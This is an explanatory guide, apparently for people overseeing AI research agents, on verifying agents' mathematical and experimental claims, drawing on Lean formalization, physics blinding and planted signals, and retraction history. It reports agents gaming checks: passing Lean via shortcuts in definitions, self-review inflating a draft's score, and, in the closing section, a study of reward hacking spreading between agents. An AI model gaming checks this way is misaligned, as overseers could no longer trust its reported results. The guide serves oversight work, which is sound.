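The overseer should write the decision rule before the agents start and have a program apply it. The rule should name the main measure and analysis, the size of effect that would matter, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. For trading volume, that means choosing between dollars and shares before anyone sees which one rises. Physicists often go further with blind analysis, hiding the result from themselves until the method is final. If the agents later discover that the rule was badly chosen, the report can include a better analysis, labelled as chosen after seeing the data.

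The combined conclusion should also give the spread of estimates, grouped by the choices that produced them. An ordinary margin of error covers only chance variation within one analysis. In Gao and Xiao's study, the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates was more than three times the typical agent's standard error for four of the six quantities. A reader who saw only one agent's estimate and margin of error would have been far too confident. Fifty agents that made the same choice should count as one entry, with a note of how many there were.

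The record should include minority findings and their evidence, because a majority of similar agents can easily be wrong. On the set of questions where the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, that judge must have been right and outvoted on at least 65 of the 1,000 questions. A counterexample or a fault in the code should never be put to a vote. In Gao and Xiao's system, a single reviewing agent found that a supposed randomization test used an invalid procedure, and this finding was enough to stop the analysis until another agent fixed the problem. When a disagreement can't be settled yet, the overseer should record which choice or assumption divides the agents and what new data would settle it.

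## Checking mathematical results

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to check agents' work, because a program can confirm that every step of a proof follows. But the agent may have proved a different statement from the one the mathematician intended, the result may already be known, or the checking program may be faulty.

### What a proof assistant settles

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. Agents have removed most of that labour. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

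In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check. An agent can find a proof by any means, including guesswork, but it has to give the kernel a complete derivation. The derivation may use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, which have passed the same check. People have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for them to inspect, and not the agent's reasoning.

The kernel can still contain mistakes. In August 2026 Leo de Moura, who created Lean, published an account of a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A second checker, written separately, is unlikely to have the same bug. Lean's website lists Comparator, a tool that exports a proof and re-checks it independently.

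### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an agent has to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean like this:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
```

In words, for every number *N* there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, that differ by at most 2. An agent can prove this almost at once. Euclid showed that there is always a prime greater than *N*, so the agent can use that prime for both *p* and *q*, which makes the difference 0.

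The obvious repair is to require that *p* and *q* be different, but the statement is still far too easy to prove. Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so by convention 11 − 17 equals 0. The agent can take any two different primes greater than *N* and call the larger one *p*, which makes *q* − *p* equal 0 again. Only the condition *p* < *q* gives the real conjecture. Lean would accept both easy proofs because every step in them is correct.

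A slip in writing a theorem in Lean can also make the statement false. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an agent told to prove or disprove the theorem could report a counterexample within seconds.

Similar mistakes occur in real research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formalization in kinetic theory, the physics of gases, in which one statement held only because a class of functions in it contained nothing but the zero function. They also cite a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements with conditions that nothing could meet. In other cases, the formal theorem is smaller than the one in the paper. OpenAI's October release included 290 papers with Lean code. By Buzzard's count,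 the code for about 38 of them did not state the main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements.

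Proving that the list is complete took about 100 mathematicians and roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The argument supposes that some simple groups are missing and studies the smallest missing one. Every smaller group inside it must be built from simple groups already on the list, as slides by Testa (2026) explain. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that the missing group must have an even number of elements, so it contains an involution, an element that changes nothing when applied twice, like a half-turn.

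Mathematicians then looked at the involution's centralizer, the set of elements that give the same result whether applied before or after the involution. The centralizer is smaller than the whole group, so its pieces are known, and mathematicians used them to try to show that the group was on the list after all. There were a great many possible centralizers, and different people worked on different cases.

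In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But the proof of one large case, the quasithin groups, depended on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

Other mathematicians had meanwhile started to rewrite the whole proof in one series of books. They were still part way through when Thomas (2015) described the project in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. The books needed corrections too. A list of errata by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, last updated in March 2022, thanks 18 readers by name for finding mistakes.

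In October 2026, the start-up Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. Its staff had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce it. The work exposed misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions in the published papers, most of them minor. The team also had to resolve 34 notable deviations from the published record. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom counted 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable, and that independent experts are satisfied with the formalization.

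The most substantial of the 34 deviations related to the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A centralizer can contain a core, which is a block with an odd number of elements. Without a core, mathematicians can see the centralizer's simple pieces and use them to identify the whole group. With one, some pieces may appear only after the core is factored out, and they may not exist as separate parts of the centralizer. In essence, the theorem lists the simple groups in which a core can occur. All of them are known, so no undiscovered simple group can have this complication. Much of the later argument relies on that, so a problem with the theorem matters far more than a misprint in a table.

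### What the classification shows about human review

The theorem survived even though many of the papers contained errors, probably because specialists had several reasons to believe each result and could usually repair a faulty step. An overseer can't count on this with a proof that an agent wrote last week. No specialists have spent years testing its ideas on examples, so an error in it may be harder to repair.

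The gap left in 1983 came more from poor bookkeeping than from poor refereeing. The mathematicians had counted an unpublished part as finished and had no shared list of statements that still lacked a proof. A graph like Prove2Me's would have shown the quasithin case as open.

With a Lean proof, nobody has to referee 15,000 pages again, but someone still has to read the definitions in the theorem's statement. According to Buzzard, the crucial ones run to about 5,600 lines and include those of all the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

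That argument works well for errors that leave a group off the list. If the definition of the Monster were wrong, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list, so the statement would be false and the agents could not have proved it. The argument is weaker for an overly broad definition, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it. Further proofs could rule this out, for example by showing that each sporadic definition fits exactly one group, with the right number of elements.

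### Left to Solve

Axiom's agents worked on one theorem, which experts had stated many times. Making sure that each formal statement matches the intended question is much harder with tens of thousands of problems.

Left to Solve is a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open mathematical problem. The agent claims a problem, works on its owner's computer and sends back a Lean proof. According to the home page, "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." On 26 November 2026 the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which only 1,939 had a Lean statement. By then, agents belonging to 119 people had sent in 520 proofs, and Lean had accepted 357. Most of the accepted proofs were of known results, and the site listed no open problems as solved.

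Within days, headlines appeared such as Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo disputed such claims in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), by which time the home page listed 45,232 problems. He wrote that thousands of the accepted entries still needed a further ruling, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong mathematical questions. DeMillo is not a neutral observer, since he has criticised formal verification since the 1970s.

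The headline figure of 2,600 is also doubtful because only 1,939 open problems had a Lean statement on 26 November. Agents would have had to solve all of those and hundreds more. Success was much rarer in tests with fixed sets of problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI systems on 68 harder Erdős problems, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. At success rates between 2.5% and 9%, agents would have solved roughly 50 to 170 of the 1,939 problems. Newer models and easier problems could raise that figure, but probably not to 2,600.

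The site's own list shows that a correct proof may not solve the problem named in its title. One of the "quickest wins" is a special case of a conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla. The conjecture concerns the Liouville function, which equals 1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In the special case, these values average out to zero, which follows from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. The full conjecture also covers products of the values at several nearby numbers, which is far more difficult. Anyone who counts accepted proofs by problem name could mistake the easy case for the full conjecture.

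Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an earlier search that shows the same gap between correct and useful answers. It covered 700 Erdős problems and flagged 212 candidate solutions, 200 of which were graded. Of these, 63 were correct and only 13 meaningful, and most were rediscoveries. An overseer should therefore report how many proofs the checker accepted, how many of those answer the intended question, and how many of those are new.

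### A checker that accepted too much

Outside Lean, agents often rely on a checking program built for a single project, which has far fewer users than Lean to find its faults. In one of the Purdue runs, agents looked for lower bounds in optimization problems, where the goal was to find the cheapest plan when some quantities must be whole numbers and some relationships are nonlinear. A lower bound guarantees that no plan can cost less than a certain amount. For each bound, the agents produced a certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program could check.

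The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. Another agent audited the work and found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. It had not enforced conditions on the range of the variables and the curvature of the functions, and some inferences that should have been exact were off by up to about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The agents repaired the pipeline, checked every record again and withdrew their claim. Only 188 of the original bounds passed, so 30% lacked a valid justification. A new run with the repaired pipeline certified 203 bounds.

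A small example shows why those conditions matter. Suppose a plan costs *x*³. The tangent at *x* = 1 is the line 3*x* − 2. For positive *x*, the cost curve bends upwards, so the line never rises above it and gives a valid lower bound. But at *x* = −3, the line is at −11 and the true cost is −27, so the bound is false. A checker that ignores the range and the curvature would accept the line in both cases.

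An invalid step can also give a true bound. The same line is still below the curve at *x* = −1, even though the curve bends downwards there and the usual justification does not apply. That may be why nobody has shown any of the withdrawn bounds to be false.

A checker can also reject good work. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI agents wrote tests for software that other agents had built, and the researchers counted 323 of the tests as invalid. They later found that a fault in their own test-running program had affected 282 of these, which failed on every program, including the reference version.

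Before the agents start, an overseer can catch both kinds of fault by testing the checker on examples with known answers. The examples should include valid proofs and, for each kind of step, a proof with a deliberate error in that step. The agents should also keep every certificate so that, if the checker is repaired, the overseer can recheck old results without repeating the search.

### Which checks to run, in order

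The easiest check should come first, so that people spend their time only on proofs that pass it. The overseer should compile the code in an isolated environment, since unfamiliar code can delete files, and then have Lean list the axioms the proof uses. Reservoir's *odd-order* shows a clean result for the Feit–Thompson theorem, with only Lean's three standard axioms listed. A `sorryAx` entry would mean that the proof contains a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on such a placeholder. Compiling a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. Buzzard needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory for Anthropic's Fermat code.

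Next, people who did not write the formal statement should compare it with the claim in the paper. The person who wrote it knows what it was supposed to mean and can easily read that meaning into it. One good method is to show a mathematician only the Lean statement, ask them to restate it in ordinary language, and compare the result with the paper. The mathematician should also try extreme cases, such as zero or two equal numbers, and find at least one example that meets all the conditions. When there are too many statements for people to read, agents can make the first comparison and people can recheck a random sample. Skipping this step is risky even if the code compiles. According to Quanta Magazine, a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors.

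Definitions need a separate check because a statement can look right and still depend on a faulty definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of agents that passed Lean's check on 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The list of axioms does not reveal such a shortcut. Definitions from Mathlib are the safest because human experts have checked them. New definitions can be long, and Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of them on top of Mathlib. An overseer can ask for short proofs that each new definition has the expected properties, includes known examples and excludes known non-examples.

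The literature search can wait until the overseer knows which theorem the proof establishes, because only that theorem is worth searching for. Agents can do much of the reading, but the overseer should be cautious when they report that nothing similar exists. In the tests that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, models found fewer than a tenth of the hardest earlier sources, and searching the full text of papers worked clearly better than searching the open web. Automated systems also recognised copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than results scattered across several earlier papers. The overseer should therefore record which collections the agents searched and describe a result as "not found" in those collections. Before the overseer announces an important result as new, it is worth asking a specialist, who may remember a theorem that appeared under another name.

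The last check is to have someone explain the proof in ordinary mathematics. The explanation should identify the main idea, show where the proof uses each condition, and say why earlier attempts failed. It can expose a mistake that the earlier checks missed. If the explanation of a proof of the twin prime conjecture is "let *p* equal *q*", a reader will see at once that the formal statement is wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira regard reading a checked proof as learning rather than review, and they are mostly right when the proof has passed every earlier check. An explanation also helps mathematicians judge whether the result matters and whether its method could solve other problems, which Lean cannot do.

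## Checking experimental and statistical results

No program can verify an experimental result the way Lean verifies a proof. Rerunning the code shows whether it gives the same number, but that number can still be wrong because of a loose cable, a biased choice of data or a cause nobody thought of. Physicists in large collaborations have developed several substitutes for a proof checker. They hide the result from themselves until the method is final, build a second instrument, give the same data to separate teams, and plant fake signals to see how their colleagues handle them.

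### Hiding the answer

Physicists who analyse particle collisions have to decide which ones are clean enough to count. Several cut-offs may be equally defensible, and each gives a slightly different result. A physicist who can see the result while choosing may drift towards the cut-off that gives the expected answer. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, calls this experimenter's bias.

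The bias also affects when people stop checking. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists commonly look for bugs when a result disagrees with theory and stop looking once it agrees. Roodman points to a possible sign of this in 14 measurements comparing the lifetimes of B mesons, which are short-lived particles. The measurements agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time.

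Blind analysis guards against this bias by fixing the method before anyone sees the answer. The KTeV experiment, which measured a subtle difference between matter and antimatter, had its software display

hidden value = ±1 × true value + *C*.

The software chose the sign and the constant *C* at random and hid both from the physicists. They could see whether the result was stable when they changed a setting, but not whether it was moving towards the value they expected. They uncovered the true result a week before announcing it.

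In a search for a new particle, physicists instead hide the part of the data where it would appear. In its 2011 data, CMS had seen slightly more pairs of photons with a combined mass of about 125 GeV than expected, a possible sign of the Higgs boson. Anyone who could see that region while choosing the rules for analysing the 2012 data might have chosen rules that enlarged the excess. *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (2015) explains that CMS therefore hid the data between 110 and 150 GeV until it had fixed and verified its procedure. When CMS looked in mid-June 2012, the number of photon pairs was about four standard deviations above what background alone would produce.

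After that point, the analysis should stay as it is. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) allows an exception when not changing it would look stupid, for example if every dark matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. To reduce the need for late changes, BABAR, an experiment in California, often had internal reviewers approve a measurement before anyone saw its result, so they had to judge the method without knowing whether the answer was welcome.

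Blinding is harder when nobody knows where a signal might appear. In that case, a team can develop its method on part of the data and apply it to the rest, but *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that the final result must leave out the part used for development. Blinding also doesn't prevent errors caused by a faulty detector.

### Building a second instrument

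A second detector can reveal faults in the first. According to Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle*, scientists designed ATLAS and CMS partly to verify each other's conclusions. The detectors record different collisions and measure photons differently, CMS with crystals and ATLAS with liquid argon, so a fault in the crystals could not produce a false sign of the Higgs boson in ATLAS.

The two collaborations also kept their results from each other. In CERN's *Higgs announcement seminar on 4 July 2012*, the spokespersons of the two experiments recall updating each other almost daily in June without telling their own colleagues what the other experiment had found. Only they and CERN's director-general knew both results.

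The papers that ATLAS and CMS submitted in July 2012 agreed well. ATLAS's paper, *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), gave the new particle's mass as 126.0 GeV, with a signal of 5.9 standard deviations. CMS's paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), gave 125.3 GeV and 5.0 standard deviations. The masses differ by 0.7 GeV, which is less than their combined uncertainty of about 0.9 GeV.

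The experiments were not fully independent because they used the same collider and relied on much of the same theory to predict the background. Both teams had also seen hints near 125 GeV in 2011, so they knew where they might hope to find a signal. Blinding helped reduce the bias this could cause, which a second detector alone would not have eliminated.

### Giving the same data to separate teams

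Some results come from only one instrument. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes on several continents, produced the first image of a black hole, in the galaxy M87. The network samples only part of the information in a full image, so many different images fit its data, and astronomers use software to choose among them. Astronomers who expected a ring might have chosen settings that produced one.

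In 2018 the collaboration divided its imaging specialists into four teams and told them not to discuss their work with one another. Two teams used a traditional method that builds an image from points of light. The other two searched for images that fitted the data and met conditions such as smoothness. When the teams compared results after seven weeks, all four had a ring brighter on its southern side.

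The collaboration then tested its software on simulated data from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. It tried thousands of combinations of settings and kept those that recovered the shapes well. This showed that the software did not turn every shape into a ring.

These checks tested the imaging choices but could not have revealed a fault in the telescope recordings, which all four teams shared. When several groups analyse the same data, *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* also advises deciding beforehand how to present the joint result.

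### Planting a false signal

LIGO's two detectors measure distortions of space smaller than a proton. In 2009, before anyone had detected a gravitational wave, LIGO and its European partner Virgo authorised about five people to secretly add fake signals by nudging the detectors' mirrors. Everyone else knew only that fake signals might be added.

In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, two LIGO scientists describe how researchers checked a strong signal that turned out to be fake. After the alert software reported it on 16 September 2010, nine people discussed it by phone for half an hour, then directed telescopes to its apparent source. Over the next six months, their colleagues looked for instrument faults, developed new analysis tools and argued about every word of a discovery paper. They estimated that noise would produce such a signal once in 7,000 years. A separate committee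 rechecked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence justified announcing a discovery. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when LIGO's director opened an envelope and told them.

The analysts had found the planted signal but appeared to have got two details wrong. They had identified two black holes, whereas the signal represented a black hole and a neutron star, and they had placed its source in the wrong part of the sky. According to LIGO, both discrepancies came from bugs in old software that the planting team had used. After allowing for those bugs, the analysts recovered the right values.

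Other planted signals were less useful. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that an earlier one fell in a period of seismic noise, which the main search discarded. The organisers revealed the answer before the analysts had examined the discarded periods, so the follow-up procedure went untested. *GW070605* (2026) describes how researchers reanalysing old LIGO data found an apparent new event, then traced it to a planted signal that nobody had documented.

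The 2010 exercise helped when a real signal arrived in September 2015. LIGO's scientists reused their checklist and confirmed that nobody had planted the signal. But the exercise tested only whether the collaboration could recognise a signal, and one success is weak evidence of how often it would announce a false one.

### OPERA's loose cable

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos that CERN sent through 730 kilometres of rock. In September 2011 the collaboration announced that the neutrinos had arrived sooner than light would have. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) put the lead at 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), six times the estimated uncertainty. The team had analysed more than 15,000 neutrinos blind, and two national measurement institutes had checked the equipment that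 synchronised the clocks in Italy and Switzerland.

The fault was in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre link between the surface and OPERA's underground clock. Physicists had measured the link's delay in 2006 and 2007, and the analysis allowed for an error of one nanosecond. From about August 2008, however, a connector was loose. The receiver got less light and took about 73 nanoseconds longer to respond, which made the neutrinos seem early. A clock that ran slightly fast partly cancelled this error.

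OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses from CERN and got the same answer. The new pulses ruled out a mistake in timing the beam, but the signal from the surface still travelled through the same connector.

OPERA's own members found the extra delay when they remeasured the fibre in December, and they had traced it to the connector by February 2012. A neighbouring detector, LVD, helped date the fault. Some cosmic-ray particles crossed both detectors, and the difference between the times the two detectors recorded jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) says that only about two such particles arrived per week, so this check needed months of data.

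In March another neighbour, ICARUS, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because ICARUS had its own timing system. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that by 8 June all four experiments at Gran Sasso had results consistent with the speed of light. It took five months from the announcement to find the fault and almost nine to settle the question.

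### BICEP2's dust

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced it had found traces of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. The evidence was a swirling pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe. Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. Astronomers can tell the two apart by comparing observations at different frequencies, but BICEP2 observed at only one.

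The team had split its data in many ways to look for instrument faults. It had also compared its map with early data from a sister telescope, which recorded the same pattern at the same frequency. These checks correctly showed that the pattern was in the sky. The team relied on models to estimate the amount of dust, and one of these used a map taken from a conference slide made by the team behind Planck, a European satellite.

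Within about two months, outside physicists including Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel argued that dust might explain the whole signal. In September, Planck's measurements showed there was probably enough dust to do so. The two teams then analysed their data together and reported at the end of January 2015, ten months after the announcement, that they had no significant evidence for gravitational waves.

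### Why a large collaboration can agree and still be wrong

Every member of OPERA relied on the same fibre. Some wanted more checks and did not sign the September paper, but no one in the group knew about the faulty connector. However many people check a calculation, they learn nothing about an input that none of them has measured again.

More data would have made OPERA's false result look more certain. Four times as many neutrinos would have halved the statistical uncertainty, from 6.9 to about 3.5 nanoseconds, but left the 73-nanosecond error unchanged. The result would then have been 7.4 times its estimated uncertainty instead of six times. That estimate covered only the problems the physicists had thought of. Similarly, BICEP2's sister telescope did not help because it could not distinguish dust either.

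Before trusting checks that agree, an overseer should list what they all have in common. The list would have included the fibre and the clock for OPERA, and the observing frequency and the dust models for BICEP2.

### What carries over to agents

Hiding the answer is easier with agents than with people. LIGO could only ask its scientists not to look at the channels that recorded planted signals, but an overseer can keep test data on a machine the agents cannot reach. Physicists cannot forget an answer they have seen, so if they find a bug afterwards, they have no sure way to fix it without bias. An overseer can correct the bug and give the analysis to a new agent that has not seen the answer.

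Blinding may also matter more with agents, because they can try so many variants of a method. If the method has no effect and an agent tests five independent variants at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks successful is 23%. With 100 variants, it is 99.4%. An agent's instructions can also bias it, as they did when Claude Code analysed the immigration data.

Planted errors also take little effort to make, so an overseer can use many more than LIGO did. The overseer might give a reviewing agent experiments in which some test examples have leaked into the training data, or in which the older method has had less training than the new one. If the agent catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 60, that limit falls to about 5%.

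Planted errors also show how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss the same four or so. If they miss the same 15, the second reviewer has caught only five errors that the first did not. People should write the planted errors or take them from real mistakes, because a model may invent only the kinds of error it can recognise.

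Separate teams of agents are a weaker check than the Event Horizon Telescope's four teams, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Checking a result with an independent instrument carries over least to AI agents, because an agent can write a second analysis program in an hour but cannot supply a second telescope.

### How independent current checks are

Few AI research systems have an outside check built in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what 24 such systems disclose. Twenty released their code, but only nine released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine reported any method for checking that their results were new, and 16 disclosed how they selected the results they presented.

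Ding and colleagues looked at nine systems that used the result of one experiment to choose the next. They asked whether anything outside the system, such as a physical measurement, decided if a result should change the next hypothesis. This was true of only one, a materials laboratory from 2020 called CAMEO, which does not use a language model. Seven relied on internal scores, benchmarks or automated reviewers, and there was no evidence of how the last one's feedback worked.

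This standard is strict. The final candidate material from another system, ChatBattery, was made in a laboratory, but Ding and colleagues did not count this test because it came only at the end. Such a test may be enough for an overseer who wants to know whether a final claim is true. The sample is also small, and one person did most of the classification. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two agreed 90% of the time on what the developers had released but only 60% of the time on how the developers checked novelty. Nobody tested whether the released code runs.

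Other evidence supports the concern about self-review. Ding and colleagues note that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when judging the output of a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. Kong and colleagues describe a system that raised its draft paper's score from 5.0 to 7.5 in one night of review and revision. The higher score means that the draft satisfied its reviewer, but the experiments could still be wrong.

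People who check an automated system's results can reach a different verdict. In 2023 A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined its X-ray data and argued that it had discovered no new materials. Such checks can be slow. When Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers to carry out ideas proposed by people or by AI, each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a single idea. The AI's ideas had looked better as proposals, but their ratings fell more than those of the human ideas once researchers had carried them out.

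Agents can do the mechanical part of checking results far more cheaply than people can, as Gao and Xiao's reanalysis of ten papers showed. But a successful rerun proves little by itself, because research code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, as Kong and colleagues point out.

### A checking sequence for one claim

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a small model's accuracy from 75% to 77%. Accuracy typically varies by about one percentage point between runs that differ only in their random seed. The table gives a possible sequence of checks. A run means training and testing one model, and the expert hours are rough guesses.

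| Check | What it can reveal | Runs | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim, the measure and the smallest gain that matters | A claim that changes to fit the results | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repeat both original runs on a clean machine | Missing files, invented numbers | 2 | 0 |
| Run each version ten times with new seeds and locked test data | A lucky result | 20 | 0 |
| Add a change known to help and one known to do nothing, with the labels hidden | A faulty or biased comparison | 20 | 0.5 |
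| Have an agent from another developer rebuild the experiment from a written description | Errors in the original code | 20 | 1 |
| List what all the checks share, then replace the most doubtful item | A shared fault, like OPERA's fibre | 20 | 4 |

The full sequence takes 82 runs and six hours of expert time. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so a real gain of two points would be easy to detect. The program that scores the runs should label the versions A and B, and nobody should learn which is which until the analysis is final. The runs with known effects can be reused for every claim about the same model, which reduces the work per claim.

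Most of the expert's time goes to the last check because it requires knowing what could go wrong outside the experiment. Here the expert might doubt the dataset and choose another on which the method should also work. For a laboratory result, the expert might doubt the measuring device. If each laboratory run takes a week, 82 runs are not feasible, and the best use of a small budget may be to send the sample to a second laboratory, along with a known material and a blank, all under coded labels.

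An overseer can stop checking a claim as soon as it fails. Putting 1,000 claims through the whole sequence would take 6,000 expert hours, or more than three years of one person's work. If 900 failed at or before the runs with new seeds, the total would be 1,050 hours. Writing down the claims would take almost half of that time, but agents could draft them for an expert to approve.

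## Stopping errors from spreading between agents

Agents can spread mistakes as well as discoveries through a shared record. An agent may build on a wrong result or copy the behaviour that produced it. Correcting the result addresses only the first problem, because an agent that has copied the behaviour can repeat it in unrelated work.

### Conclusions that rest on many results

If a conclusion depends on 50 results that each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that it rests on an error is

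1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39.

A check that catches nine out of ten errors would reduce the chance of at least one error among the 50 results to about 5%. The chance would also be lower if errors were correlated. In the extreme case, where the results are either all right or all wrong, it is only 1%, but an error would leave no correct results to build on.

A conclusion that rests on an error may still be true. The classification of finite simple groups survived dozens of errors in its published proofs. But nobody can be sure of the conclusion until someone finds the error and repairs the argument.

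When deciding what to check first, an overseer should also consider how many other results depend on each one. If a result has a probability *p* of being wrong, and *d* other results depend on it directly or indirectly, the expected number of results affected is *p* × (1 + *d*). This is about 1.0 for a lemma that supports 200 results and has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and 0.2 for an isolated result with a 20% chance of being wrong. It makes sense to check the lemma first, even though the isolated result is 40 times as likely to be wrong.

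### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased model produced them, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result on average. The company promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

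Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a reference. A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

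By October 9, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%). The share with errors could be much higher, since few can have had a careful reader in three days.

The withdrawal worked well because OpenAI could tell which manuscripts used the faulty construction and withdrew them together. But it had published all three before anyone caught the error in the first. A complete Lean proof of that manuscript would have exposed the mistake. The withdrawal also couldn't reach anyone outside the company who had already started building on the results.

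### Retracted papers that stay in use

Scientific journals also have difficulty stopping errors from spreading, on a larger scale. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited another paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

Schneider and other colleagues had earlier tracked citations of a clinical trial which reported that omega-3 supplements helped people with a lung disease. The journal retracted the paper in 2008 because the data were false. Of the 112 later papers whose citations they could read, 107 did not mention the retraction. Some researchers work from a copy they saved years ago, and others take the citation from another paper without opening the original.

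Journals also rarely trace an error to the papers that depend on it. Alison Avenell and colleagues studied 88 medical reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. Without those trials, the findings of about half of the 88 would probably have changed. Avenell's team wrote to the authors, but a year later few had published a correction.

An overseer has more control than a journal because a program can change a result's status everywhere in the shared record and refuse to run any code that uses the result. But agents also keep their own notes, where a false result can remain after its withdrawal, like a saved copy of a retracted paper.

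### How agents copy a violation

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and preregistered each one, fixing the design, sample size and predictions in advance.

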